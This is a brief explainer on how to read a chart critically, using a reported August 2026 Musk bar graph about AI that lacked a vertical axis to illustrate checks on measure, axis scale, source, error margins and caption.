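In August 2026 Elon Musk posted a bar graph on X with the words "AI is a supersonic tsunami". Novak (2026) reports in *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means* that the graph's blue bars grew taller from July 2023 to July 2026 and that it had no vertical axis. This is an extreme case, but readers can check the axes of any chart.

The first question about a chart is what it measures. Novak wondered whether Musk's bars stood for AI spending, data-centre investment or a benchmark. Investment reflects what companies expect to earn, and a benchmark shows how well models do on a set of tests. Neither measures AI's effect on jobs or the economy.

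The scale and starting point of the axis matter just as much. Musk's chatbot Grok described the bars as still near zero around November 2024, 20 months before the last one. If the axis is linear and starts at zero, the growth must have been fast. A quantity that doubled every year would have been at 32% of its final value by then, while one that doubled every four months would have been at 3%. But if the axis starts just below the lowest value, a rise of a few per cent could produce the same picture.

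A reader can next check the source and the margin of error. If the bars show spending, the reader can look for company accounts and check whether the figures include planned spending. If the bars show time horizons, the last one could have an interval as wide as Claude Opus 4.6's, and the reader also needs to know the success rate and the kind of task. The reader can also ask why the graph starts in July 2023, since an earlier start might show whether the recent growth is unusual.

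The last check is whether the data support the caption. The bars in Musk's chart stop in July 2026, so they could show only past growth even if its axis were labelled. "Tsunami" suggests something enormous is about to hit, and supporting that claim would require an extrapolation and separate evidence about AI's effects.
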